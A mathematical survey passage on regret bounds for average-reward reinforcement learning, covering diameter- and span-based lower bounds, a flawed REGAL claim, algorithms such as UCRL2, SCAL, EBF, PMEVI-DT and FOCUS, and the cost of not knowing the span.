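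Now choose $\varepsilon=\sqrt{m\delta/(2T)}$, which makes the last term $1/4$. On average over the $m$ models, the learner then uses the good action in little more than a quarter of its steps. Low still takes up about half of them, so nearly a quarter of all steps go to ordinary actions in Low, each with a gap of about $\varepsilon/(2\delta)$. The leftover term in the regret identity cannot reduce the total if the run starts in Low, the worst-placed state. Hence at least one of the models has

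$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \gtrsim\ \frac T4\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2\delta}=\frac1{8\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{mT}{\delta}}\approx0.088\sqrt{\frac{mT}{\delta}}.$$

With $m\approx SA/4$ and $1/\delta=D/4$, this is about $0.022\sqrt{DSAT}$. The neglected terms shrink as $m$, $D$ and $T/(DSA)$ grow.

The lower bound grows only with the square root of the diameter because the diameter has two opposing effects. In a slower model, each missed arrival in High loses more reward, since High lasts longer. But a change of fixed size $\varepsilon$ is easier to detect in a slower model, because it is larger relative to $\delta$.

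### The constant, the conditions and an example

The theorem of Jaksch and colleagues quoted in the first section has the constant 0.015. Its condition $S,A\ge10$ limits the loss from rounding the numbers of copies and actions down to integers. The condition $D\ge20\log_AS$ makes the diameter large enough to accommodate the tree. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because no model with $S$ states and $A$ actions has a diameter below $\log_AS-3$. The condition $T\ge DSA$ keeps $\varepsilon$ well below $\delta$. For smaller $T$, $\sqrt{DSAT}$ would exceed $T$, which regret cannot do.

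Take $D=100$, $S=20$, $A=10$ and $T=10^8$. Then $\delta=0.04$, and there are ten copies with four candidate actions each, so $m=40$. The value of $\varepsilon$ chosen above is $0.000089$, so the good action succeeds with probability 0.040089 and every other action with probability 0.04. Three calculations of the unavoidable regret give different numbers:

| Calculation | Regret |
|---|---|
| Theorem as stated, $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ | 21,200 |
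| Last line of the published proof, $0.015\sqrt{mT/\delta}$ | 4,700 |
| Argument above, including the neglected terms | 25,900 |

Since $m\le SA/4$ and $1/\delta=D/4$, the last line of the published proof supports at most a quarter of the constant stated in the theorem. The argument above does reach the stated constant here, and also confirms the loss of 300 in the first section's example. Anyone who quotes the bound at a specific horizon should check which constant the proof supports.

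A loss of 25,900 is small compared with the 50 million that optimal play earns over the same run, but it is about half of the 56,000 that a learner would lose by never using the good action. The instance-dependent formula does not give a useful bound at this horizon. In the merged model with this $\varepsilon$, each of the 39 ordinary actions adds about 10,700 to $K(M)$, so $K(M)\log T$ is about 7.7 million, far more than the 56,000 lost by never using the good action.

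### Replacing the diameter with the span

In the two-state block, the span of the optimal bias is $h=1/(2\delta+\varepsilon)$. This lies between $1/(3\delta)$ and $1/(2\delta)$ whenever $\varepsilon\le\delta$, so it is proportional to $D$. The tree adds little. According to *Finite Constant Frontiers*, each step of distance from the good copy lowers the bias by $g^*$. In the example, the block contributes 12.5 and the tree at most 2. The hard models therefore also prove that, for any algorithm and any $c\ge1$, some model with span at most $c$ forces regret of order

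$$\sqrt{c\,SAT}$$

once $T$ is large enough. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* states the bound in this form for weakly communicating models.

The span is the better measure because it counts only the reward lost in moving between states, while the diameter counts all the steps. *REGAL* gives a two-state example. State 2 has a reward of 1 per step and no exit. State 1 has a reward of 0.9 per step, and one of its two actions moves to state 2 with probability 0.01. The diameter is infinite because nothing leads back to state 1, so a guarantee in terms of $D$ is empty. The trip to state 2 takes 100 steps on average and loses 0.1 in reward per step, so the span is 10 and a guarantee in terms of the span still holds.

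Unreachable states also cause problems for algorithms. UCRL2 assumes that an unseen state gives the maximum reward, and its confidence sets never rule out a tiny chance of reaching it. Jaksch and colleagues point out that UCRL2 therefore fails to settle on an optimal policy. An upper limit on the span solves this by limiting how much better an unseen state can be than the states the learner already knows.

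### How mixing time compares

Some papers measure slowness by the mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. Ortner defines it as the number of steps after which, for every starting state and policy, the probability of being in any given set of states is within 1/4 of its stationary value. In the two-state block with $\delta=0.04$, the mixing time is 9 steps, which is of the same order as the span.

For rewards in $[0,1]$, the bias span is at most $2t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. If two copies of the process start in different states and both follow the optimal policy, their expected rewards at any step differ by at most the total variation distance between their state distributions. This distance starts at 1 or less and at least halves every $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ steps, so the differences add up to at most $t_{\mathrm{mix}}(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots)=2t_{\mathrm{mix}}$.

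The bias span does not bound the mixing time, because a model with the same reward everywhere has span 0 and can have any mixing time. The mixing time depends on the slowest-mixing policy, even one that no sensible learner would use, and it is infinite if some policy never settles into a single stationary distribution.

When every policy mixes, Ortner proves that regret is at most $4\log(8T^2/\delta')\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}SAT}$ with probability $1-\delta'$ for large $T$. His algorithm needs to know $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ in advance and loops over all $A^S$ policies, so its value is theoretical. He calls the rate best possible based on the lower bound by Jaksch and colleagues, but their joined model is outside his class, because a policy that never moves along the tree stays in the copy where it starts and so does not mix.

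The argument works if we change the model slightly, so that a single High state falls to a random one of $k$ Low states, each with its own hidden good action. The learner visits each Low state about $T/(2k)$ times and has to search among about $A$ actions there, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{AT/(k\delta)}$. Over all $k$ Low states, the regret is of order $\sqrt{kAT/\delta}$. This is of order $\sqrt{t_{\mathrm{mix}}SAT}$ because the model mixes in a constant times $1/\delta$ steps. Assuming that every policy mixes therefore does not improve the worst-case rate.

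### A lower bound that was too high

Bartlett and Tewari claimed a stronger result in *REGAL*. They defined the one-way diameter $D_{\mathrm{ow}}$, which lies between the span and $D$, as the longest expected travel time to the best-placed state. They claimed that for any algorithm, there is a model with one-way diameter at most $d$ on which the regret is at least $c_0\,d\sqrt{SAT}$ for every $T>SA$, where $c_0$ is a universal constant. They only sketched the proof.

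As stated, the theorem cannot hold for short runs, because the claimed regret exceeds $T$ when $T < c_0^2d^2SA$. This leaves open the more interesting case of long runs.

In the model, the good action is available only in High. From Low, the learner moves up to High with probability $\alpha=1/d$ whichever action it takes. From High, it falls to Low with probability $\delta$ under an ordinary action and $\delta-\varepsilon$ under the good one. The proof sketch takes $\delta=\alpha^2$ and $\varepsilon=\delta\sqrt{SA/T}$. Finding the good action takes a constant times $SA\,\delta/\varepsilon^2$ tries, and each try loses about $\varepsilon/\alpha$. The product is of order $\sqrt{SAT}/\alpha=d\sqrt{SAT}$.

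The error is in the number of tries. With these values, $SA\,\delta/\varepsilon^2$ equals $T/\delta$, which is far more than the $T$ steps available. A learner that never finds the good action loses at most about

$$T\cdot\frac\varepsilon\alpha=\alpha\sqrt{SAT}=\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{d}.$$

So the largest possible loss in this model shrinks as $d$ grows, while the claimed loss increases. With $d=10$, $S=20$, $A=10$ and $T=10^8$, the claimed loss is 1.4 million times $c_0$, but a learner that never uses the good action loses only 11,700.

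Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, reworked the argument with a free choice of probabilities and obtained only $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{ow}}SAT}$. A bad decision in High can lose an amount of order $D_{\mathrm{ow}}$, but the learner loses it over roughly the next $D_{\mathrm{ow}}$ steps, at no more than 1 per step. They suspected that the original argument counted this full loss at every step, and so counted the same loss many times. They conjectured that $\sqrt{DSAT}$ is the correct rate.

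The conjecture was right, and the variance of the bias explains why. In the fourth section, each try of an action with a small gap $\Delta$ gave about $\Delta^2/(2V)$ of evidence, where $V$ is the variance of $b^*$ at the next state. Searching $SA$ pairs with this variance can force regret of order $\sqrt{V\,SAT}$. The claim in *REGAL* would have the right form if $V$ could be as large as $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2$ at every step, but the total variance over a run is much smaller than $T\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2$.

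To see this, shift $b^*$ so that it lies between 0 and $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$. At an optimal pair, the expected bias of the next state is $b^*(s)+g^*-r(s,a)$, and $g^*-r(s,a)$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Hence

$$V(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[b^*(s')^2\big]-\big(b^*(s)+g^*-r(s,a)\big)^2\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[b^*(s')^2\big]-b^*(s)^2+2\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*).$$

Over $T$ steps, the first two terms cancel except at the ends, so the sum is at most $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2+2T\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$. Suboptimal pairs add at most $2\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$ times the sum of their gaps, which is small for a good learner. The average variance per step is therefore at most about $2\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$. With a reward of at most 1 per step, a process that has dropped from the best state to the worst needs about $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$ steps to recover, so such drops must be rare.

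The hard model of Jaksch and colleagues has a variance of about $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)/2$ at every step, which is the largest possible order. The model in *REGAL* has a span of about $1/\alpha$, but its variance in High is only about $\delta/\alpha^2=1$, so even with the best choice of $\varepsilon$ it forces regret only of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, which does not grow with the span.

The claim seemed plausible because the diameter of this model is $D=1/\delta=d^2$, so the claimed rate $d\sqrt{SAT}$ equals $\sqrt{DSAT}$, the rate that Jaksch and colleagues had proved. However, their theorem is about the hardest model with a given diameter, and this model is far from the hardest.

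*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret is at most of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, in every weakly communicating model with span at most $H$. Since the span is at most $D_{\mathrm{ow}}$, the lower bound in *REGAL* is false for large $d$.

### How algorithms reached the bound

UCRL2 has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$. After $N$ tries of a state-action pair, the algorithm allows the transition probabilities to be off by about $\sqrt{S/N}$ in total, and its analysis multiplies this by the largest possible difference in bias, which is up to $D$. But in the direction of the true $b^*$, the estimate is off by only about $\sqrt{V/N}$, which does not depend on $S$. Allowing for errors in every direction contributes a factor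 of $\sqrt S$, and using the range of the bias when its standard deviation would suffice contributes $\sqrt D$.

REGAL replaced $D$ with the span in the regret bound by choosing the optimistic model that maximizes the gain minus a penalty proportional to the span. The right penalty depends on how often the learner will visit each state-action pair before it next changes its policy, so the learner cannot set it in advance and this version cannot be run. REGAL.C instead considers only models with span at most a known $H$, but nobody knows how to solve its optimization problem efficiently. REGAL.D does not need $H$, but its regret bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$.

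SCAL, which Fruit and colleagues published in 2018, made the known-span approach practical. It plans by value iteration, which repeatedly applies the right side of the optimality equation, and it truncates the values so that none exceeds the smallest by more than $H$.

Zhang and Ji removed the two remaining factors, $\sqrt S$ and the square root of the span, with their algorithm EBF. It estimates the bias from the learner's own path. Under optimal play from state $s$ to state $s'$, the rewards above $g^*$ along the way add up, on average, to $b^*(s)-b^*(s')$. Many such trips narrow down $b^*$, so the algorithm needs to guard against errors mainly in one direction, which removes the $\sqrt S$. The variance bound from the previous heading removes the other factor. If $N_t$ is the number of earlier tries of the pair used at step $t$ and $V_t$ its variance, the errors add up to

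$$\sum_t\sqrt{\frac{V_t}{N_t}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_tV_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_t\frac1{N_t}}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)\,T}\,\sqrt{SA\log T}.$$

EBF still needs to know $H$ in advance, although a variant attains the diameter rate $\sqrt{DSAT}$ without knowing $D$. EBF also has to solve an optimization problem with a non-convex constraint, and Zhang and Ji could not find an efficient way to do this.

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret* (2024) introduced PMEVI-DT, which reaches the optimal rate without taking the span as input and has a running time of order $DS^3AT$. It also estimates the bias from the data. During value iteration, it projects each new set of values onto the biases consistent with the data, and it uses the variance of the next state's bias to limit how optimistic any transition estimate can be.

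*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) introduces FOCUS, an algorithm that treats the problem as discounted with discount factor $1-1/T$, which changes the regret by at most twice the span. FOCUS truncates values as SCAL does and adds a bonus to each state-action pair that depends on the estimated variance. The leading term of its regret is $\sqrt{SA\,V}$, where $V$ is the variance met along the path, so the regret is almost independent of $T$ when transitions are deterministic and rewards are known. FOCUS works with or without advance knowledge of the span, but takes longer to reach the optimal rate without it.

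The table compares the rates without constants and logarithms. The last column uses $S=20$, $A=10$, $T=10^8$, $D=100$ and a span of 12.5.

| Algorithm | Regret | Needs the span in advance | Efficient to compute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | No | Yes | 63,000,000 |
| REGAL.C | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)S\sqrt{AT}$ | Yes | No | 7,900,000 |
| SCAL | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)S\sqrt{AT}$ | Yes | Yes | 7,900,000 |
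| EBF | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ | Yes | No | 500,000 |
| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ | No | Yes | 500,000 |
| FOCUS | $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$ | No | Yes | 500,000 |

"Matching" refers only to the order of growth. Including its constant and logarithm, UCRL2's guarantee in the example is about 10 billion at 99% confidence, a hundred times the number of steps. It is uninformative until $T$ is about $1.5\times10^{12}$. EBF's guarantee requires $H\ge20$, and even for $H=20$ its formula gives about 2 billion. The lower bound of 25,900 is therefore not a prediction of the regret that a known algorithm will achieve in this example.

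### Linear mixture models

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are useless if there are millions of them. Many papers therefore assume that a short list of unknown numbers determines all the transitions. In a linear mixture model,

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a,s'),\theta\rangle,$$

where the learner knows the feature vectors $\phi(s,a,s')\in\mathbb R^d$ and has to learn only the vector $\theta\in\mathbb R^d$. The dimension $d$ takes over the role of $S$ and $A$.

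*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs* (2021) proves a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{DT}$ with the Low/High model again, but with a different set of actions. Each action is a list of $d-1$ signs, plus or minus, and the model contains a hidden list of the same length. An action moves up with probability

$$\delta+\frac{\eta}{d-1}\,(\text{matching signs}-\text{wrong signs}),$$

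so the best action matches every sign and succeeds with probability $\delta+\eta$.

The rate follows from the same balance as before. One wrong sign lowers the success probability by $2\eta/(d-1)$. Each try therefore gives evidence of order $\eta^2/((d-1)^2\delta)$ about a single sign. Over $T$ steps this evidence stays of order 1 if $\eta$ is about $(d-1)\sqrt{\delta/T}$. The learner then gets a fixed share of the signs wrong and loses an amount of order $\eta/\delta$ per step, which adds up to

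$$T\cdot\frac\eta\delta\approx(d-1)\sqrt{\frac T\delta}.$$

The tabular construction gives a weaker bound here than the construction with signs, by a factor of at least $\sqrt d$. A table of transition probabilities is a linear mixture model with $d=S^2A$, so the tabular bound $\sqrt{DSAT}$ is at most $\sqrt{dDT}$.

Chae, Hong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* that the span of this model is $1/(2\delta+\eta)$. For large enough $T$, the span again lies between $1/(3\delta)$ and $1/(2\delta)$, so we can also write the lower bound as $d\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)T}$. With $d=10$, a span of 12.5 and $T=10^8$, the bound is about 350,000, ignoring constants, regardless of the number of states.

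Their algorithm, UCLK-C, is efficient and needs an upper limit $H$ on twice the span. Up to logarithms, they prove regret of order

$$d\sqrt{HT}+H\sqrt{dT}+d^{7/4}HT^{1/4}.$$

The paper concludes that its upper bound matches the lower bound, but the theorem proves this only for models whose span $H$ is at most of order $d$, a condition the paper leaves out. The first two terms of the upper bound both grow like $\sqrt T$, and the second is larger whenever $H$ exceeds $d$. For a span of 1,000 and $d=10$, the second term is about 14 times the first for every $T$.

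Linear MDPs are a related class in which the features depend only on the state and action, and the unknown part of the model depends on the next state. The lower bound $d\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)T}$ also holds for this class, but Chae and colleagues listed closing the gap between this bound and the best upper bound as an open problem.

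## What a learner loses when it does not know the span

A learner that does not know $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$ can still reach the worst-case rate $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}$, but it needs more steps to do so. The span determines how long it is worth searching for a better part of the environment. Many algorithms therefore require an upper bound $H$ on the span, and without one they may search too little or too much.

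### What the limit does

Suppose a learner earns 1/2 per step by staying in a familiar state. Another action there has earned nothing and changed nothing in $n$ tries, but it may still lead, with a probability of order $1/n$, to a state the learner has never seen. If that state could be worth any amount, one more try would always look worthwhile. The truncation introduced by SCAL prevents any state from looking more than $H$ better than the worst one. One more try then gains at most about $H/n$ and loses 1/2, so the learner gives up after about $2H$ tries.

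FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, adds a bonus of at least $32HU/N$ to a pair's value after $N$ tries, where $U$ is the logarithm of $9S^2AT/\delta$ and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. In the example, the bonus falls below 1/2 after about $64HU$ tries. If the learner has to search like this at all $SA$ pairs, it loses on the order of $HSA$, up to logarithms.

If $H$ is too small, the learner gives up before it finds a state worth finding, and if $H$ is too large, it pays for searches that cannot pay off. With $H=2\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$, Zamir and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

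$$\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}+\mathrm{sp}(b^*)S^2A,$$

up to logarithms. The first term dominates once $T$ exceeds $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)S^3A$. This threshold is the burn-in, the number of steps before the guarantee reaches the optimal rate.

Knowing the span does not entirely remove the regret from searching. For any $D\ge4\lceil\log_AS\rceil$, any $T\le DSA/32$ and any algorithm, the same paper gives a model with diameter at most $D$ on which the regret is at least $T/4$. Only one state in this model gives a reward, of 1 per step, and only one action in one state leads there, with probability $2/D$. The model's span is proportional to $D$, so even an algorithm that knows the span must incur extra regret of at least order $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SA$. Zamir and colleagues conjecture that this order is achievable, which would make the additional factor $S$ in their guarantee unnecessary.

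### Two worlds that look the same until the search succeeds

When the learner does not know the span, its extra regret grows with the square of the span. The argument compares two models with the same two states, the rich world and the poor world.

The learner starts in state 1. Staying there earns 1/2. Trying to leave earns nothing and leads to state 2 with probability $1/B$, where $B>2$. In state 2, one action earns nothing and leads back to state 1, and the other earns 1. In the rich world, the rewarding action keeps the learner in state 2, so the learner can repeat it forever. In the poor world, it sends the learner back to state 1.

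| | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Reach state 2 and stay | Stay in state 1 |
| Optimal gain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Span | $B$ | 1/2 |
| Diameter | $B$ | $B$ |

Until the learner reaches state 2, its data have the same distribution in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Let $q$ be the probability that it does not reach state 2 within $T$ steps. If it does not, it earns at most 1/2 per step in the rich world, where 1 is possible, so its regret there is at least $qT/2$. If this regret is below $T/4$, then $q<1/2$.

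Now let $N$ be the number of attempts to leave up to the first arrival. Each attempt succeeds with probability $1/B$, so the probability of arriving is $\mathbb E[N]/B$, and $q<1/2$ requires $\mathbb E[N]>B/2$. In the poor world every attempt has a gap of $\frac12(1-\frac1B)$. The leftover term in the regret identity cannot help the learner, because state 1 is the worst-placed state. Hence

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T;\text{rich})<\frac T4\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Reg}(T;\text{poor})\ \ge\ \frac{B-1}{4}.$$

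A learner that knows the span is at most 1/2 can rule out the rich world and never try to leave, while one that knows the span is $B$ should search for it.

For larger models, Zamir and colleagues put state 1 at the root of a tree in which one of roughly $SA/2$ state-action pairs, unknown to the learner, leads to the rewarding state. The learner has to try each pair a number of times proportional to $B$, so it loses an amount of order $BSA$ in the poor world.

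### The theorem and an example

The resulting theorem rules out a whole family of guarantees. Choose $S,A\ge2$, an exponent $\alpha$ with $1\le\alpha<2$, and a factor $\beta\ge1$ that stands for constants and logarithms and may depend on $T$. There is a universal constant $c$ such that for every $T>SA(c\beta)^{4/(2-\alpha)}$ and every algorithm, two communicating models with $S$ states and $A$ actions exist on which the algorithm cannot satisfy both times

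$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\sqrt{\beta\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SAT}+\beta\,SA\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^{\alpha}.$$

In the paper's wording, the two models are fixed before the algorithm, but the proof chooses them afterwards because it hides the exit at a pair that the algorithm explores late. An algorithm written for two fixed models would know where the exit is and could skip most of the search.

With $S=A=10$, $T=10^6$ and constants ignored, the leading term $\sqrt{SAT}$ in the poor world is 10,000. The table compares the loss from a full search in the poor world with the leading term in the rich world.

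| $B$ | Loss from searching in the poor world, $BSA$ | Leading term in the rich world, $\sqrt{BSAT}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 316,000 |

A learner that keeps its regret near 10,000 in the poor world cannot complete the search once $B$ passes about 100, so its regret in the rich world is at least about $T/4=250{,}000$. This exceeds the leading term until $B$ reaches 625, so no single learner can meet both targets when $B$ is between about 100 and 625.

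A guarantee could allow the larger loss if it included a large enough extra term. At $B=100$, the term $SA\,B^{1.5}$ is 100,000, and adding the leading term still gives less than 250,000. The term $SA\,B^2$ is a million, which equals the length of the run, so a guarantee that contains it gives no useful bound here. Exponents just below 2 are also too small, but the conflict appears only at longer horizons, at about $T=10^{14}$ for $\alpha=1.9$.

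These figures illustrate the exponents and are not proven losses. The constant $c$ in the proof is about 45,000, so for ten states and ten actions the theorem applies only when $T$ is at least about $4\times10^{20}$, even with $\alpha=\beta=1$.

The argument does not rule out a guarantee in terms of the diameter. The diameter is $B$ in both worlds, so $\sqrt{DSAT}$ is large enough to cover the regret from searching in either of them once $T$ exceeds $BSA$. The conflict also disappears if the learner can query a simulator at any state-action pair, because a single query in state 2 tells the two worlds apart. Zamir and colleagues point out that algorithms learning from a simulator need no more samples without prior knowledge of the span than with it.

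### A limit that grows with the horizon

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) left open whether a learner without prior knowledge of the span could have regret that depends on it. The paper suggests that the answer is probably no, partly because of a flaw in REGAL.D, the version of REGAL that does not take $H$ as an input.

The answer turned out to be yes for large $T$, because a learner can let its limit grow with the horizon. Any fixed span eventually falls below such a limit. FOCUS uses $H=\sqrt{T/(S^3A)}$, which is the largest value for which the search term $HS^2A$ does not exceed $\sqrt{SAT}$. Up to logarithms, its regret is then at most of order

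$$\sqrt{(\mathrm{sp}(b^*)+1)SAT}+\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2S^3A.$$

With $S=A=10$ and $T=10^6$, $H$ is 10. In an environment with $B=100$, the guarantee is therefore vacuous until $T$ reaches about $10^8$.

PMEVI-DT, the algorithm from *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, limits the span to $T^{1/5}$ in the same way. A user who knows something about $b^*$ can add that knowledge as a further constraint. The algorithm's regret bound has a large extra term of order $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)S^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$. Because $T^{9/20}$ grows almost as fast as $\sqrt T$, the bound's $\sqrt T$ term dominates only when $T$ is very large.

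The next table compares burn-ins for $S=A=10$ and a span of 100, without constants and logarithms.

| | Span known | Burn-in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Yes | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SA$ | $10^4$ |
| FOCUS | Yes | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)S^3A$ | $10^6$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | No | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2SA$ | $10^6$ |
| FOCUS | No | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2S^3A$ | $10^8$ |
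| PMEVI-DT | No | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ | $10^{80}$ |

In this example, according to both the lower bounds and the guarantees for FOCUS, a learner that does not know the span needs a hundred times as many steps to reach the optimal rate as one that does, a factor equal to the span.

### Why the learner cannot estimate the span first

It would be natural to estimate the span from a first batch of data and then use the estimate as $H$. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, show that this can take arbitrarily long. Their example has three states, which we can call Safe, Gate and Prize:

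- In Safe, the learner can stay for a reward of 1/2 or move to Gate for nothing.
- In Gate, every action earns nothing. The learner can wait, which leads to Prize with probability $p$ at each step, or return to Safe.
- In Prize, the learner can stay for a random reward of 0 or 1 with mean $R$, or return to Safe for nothing.

If $R$ is below 1/2, the best policy is to stay in Safe. Safe can be reached from every other state in one step with no reward, so the span is 1/2. If $R$ is above 1/2, the best policy is to stay in Prize. Reaching Prize from Safe takes $1+1/p$ steps on average, each of which earns 0 instead of $R$, so the span is $R(1+p)/p$. With $p=0.01$, the span is 0.5 for $R=0.499$ and 50.6 for $R=0.501$.

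To give a useful upper estimate, the learner has to determine on which side of 1/2 the mean $R$ lies. The evidence inequality from the third section also holds for a run that stops at a time that the data determine. If the learner's estimate must be at least the true span, and at most 40 above it, with probability 99.5%, the inequality gives the minimum number of samples of the reward in Prize:

| Distance of $R$ from 1/2 | Span if $R$ is below 1/2 | Span if $R$ is above 1/2 | Samples needed |
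|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 51.5 | 6,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50.6 | 655,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 65,500,000 |

Tuynman and colleagues prove that for any number of samples $n$, any tolerance and any failure probability below about 0.009, there is an ergodic model with three states, two actions and span 1/2 on which every algorithm that meets the tolerance in all models needs more than $n$ samples on average. This holds even if the algorithm can sample any state-action pair. Therefore, no function of $S$, $A$ and the span can bound the number of samples needed.

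The span is hard to estimate here because it jumps when the optimal policy changes, while the gain barely moves. Because the gain changes so little, a learner can keep its regret low without estimating the span. If $R=0.501$ and the learner stays in Safe for a million steps, its regret is 1,000, compared with about 17,000 at the worst-case rate for this span, $\sqrt{50.6\times6\times10^6}$.

The diameter does not have this problem, because it depends only on travel times. In the example it is 101, whatever $R$ is. Tuynman and colleagues compute an upper estimate of the diameter $D$ that is at most $4D$, and use it in place of $H$. This takes on the order of $D^2(S+\log(1/\delta))$ samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors. The method works well if the diameter is close to the span and badly if the diameter is much larger.

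Zamir and colleagues suggest that the learner spend at most $\sqrt{T/(S^3A)}$ steps on estimating the diameter and then use the smaller of the estimate and the growing limit. This matters most when transitions are deterministic, where the growing limit alone adds a term of order $\sqrt{SAT}$ to a regret that would otherwise be of order $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)SA$. The diameter estimate removes this term for large $T$ if the model is communicating.

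Even knowing the span is not enough if the learner must identify a nearly optimal policy as well as earn reward. In another example from Tuynman and colleagues, the first state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process leaves it with a tiny probability. The learner can return only by taking the right action in each of the other states. With ten states, ten actions and a tolerance of 0.1 in the gain, the process leaves the first state about once in 600 million steps. Until then, the learner has no regret but has learned nothing about how to return, and a policy that cannot return has a gain of zero.

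### Bandits with hidden states

In the results so far, not knowing the span raises worst-case regret only at shorter horizons. If the learner also cannot see the states, not knowing the span changes how regret grows on a fixed model. Hira, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, study bandits in which each arm has its own state that changes over time. The learner chooses one arm per step and sees only the reward. It does not know how many states an arm has, and in some versions it may switch arms only after certain rewards. Regret compares the learner with the best single arm, played throughout. This benchmark is demanding if unplayed arms stay in the same state or tend to move to worse ones, because no strategy can beat it by more than a constant.

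Their lower bound concerns consistent learners that switch rarely, which means that the number of times the learner leaves an arm is at most a fixed sublinear function of its plays of that arm. For every such learner, and every bandit with a single best arm whose gain is below 1,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\log T}\to\infty.$$

The authors expect that the condition on switching is unnecessary when idle arms do not improve.

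To see why, take two ordinary arms that pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.4. In a rival model, each play of the worse arm moves it with probability $\varepsilon$ into a hidden state that pays 1 on every later play. This makes it the better arm, however small $\varepsilon$ is. As with the rarely reached state in the third section, ruling out such a rival takes at least about $1/\varepsilon$ plays per unit of $\log T$:

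| $\varepsilon$ | Span of the worse arm in the rival | Plays needed per unit of $\log T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 99.5 |
| 0.001 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

If the learner knew the arms had no hidden states, 49.7 plays would be enough. Without that knowledge, it must rule out every $\varepsilon$, so no multiple of $\log T$ is enough. A known limit on the span removes the later rows and makes the requirement finite.

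Hira and colleagues use such a limit in an algorithm called UCB-NOM. At time $t$ it computes for each arm $a$ the index

$$\hat g_a+\frac{f(t)}{N_a}\Big(\sqrt{N_a\log\frac{1+N_a}{\delta(t)}}+W_a\Big),$$

where $\hat g_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_a$ its number of plays and $W_a$ the number of times the learner has switched to it. The function $f$ stands in for the span, and $\delta(t)$ is a small error probability such as $1/t^2$. The square root allows for noise, and $W_a$ allows for the possibility that the arm was in a bad state at each return. The algorithm plays the arm with the highest index until its number of plays has doubled, and then until the next moment at which it may switch. Doubling keeps $W_a$ at the order of $\log N_a$.

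Suppose the learner knows a limit $D$ on the arms' spans and on the average wait before it may switch. With $f$ constant at a suitable multiple of $D$, and a single best arm, the regret is

$$O\Big(\sum_{a:\,g_a<g^*}\frac{D^2\log T}{g^*-g_a}\Big),$$

where $g_a$ is the gain of arm $a$ and $g^*$ the highest gain. The number of hidden states does not appear.

Without a known limit on the span, $f$ must grow to infinity, as the limit in FOCUS does. The leading term becomes $f(T)^2\log T$, which can grow almost as slowly as $\log T$, but a slower $f$ also takes longer to exceed the true span. The detailed version of the theorem requires $f$ to grow more slowly than $(\log T)^{1/4}$. For example, $f(t)=(\log t)^{1/5}$ passes 10 only at $t=e^{100{,}000}$. Multiplying this $f$ by 10 makes it pass 10 within the first few steps, but also multiplies the leading term by 100.

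No choice of $f$ gives a worst-case guarantee over all these bandits. For every $T$ and every algorithm, Hira and colleagues construct a bandit on which the algorithm's regret is at least $0.0022\,T$. They take $\varepsilon$ of order $1/T$, so the span grows in proportion to $T$. With a known limit $D$, the worst-case regret is of order $D\sqrt{T\log T}$ for a fixed number of arms.

### Why the logarithmic bound for communicating models survives

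The constant $K(M)$ is finite for communicating models, and Boone's algorithm attains it without knowing the span, because the learner knows the set of states and can reach all of them. In the poor world, the learner loses about $B/2$ by visiting state 2, but it needs only a few visits to find out whether it can stay there.

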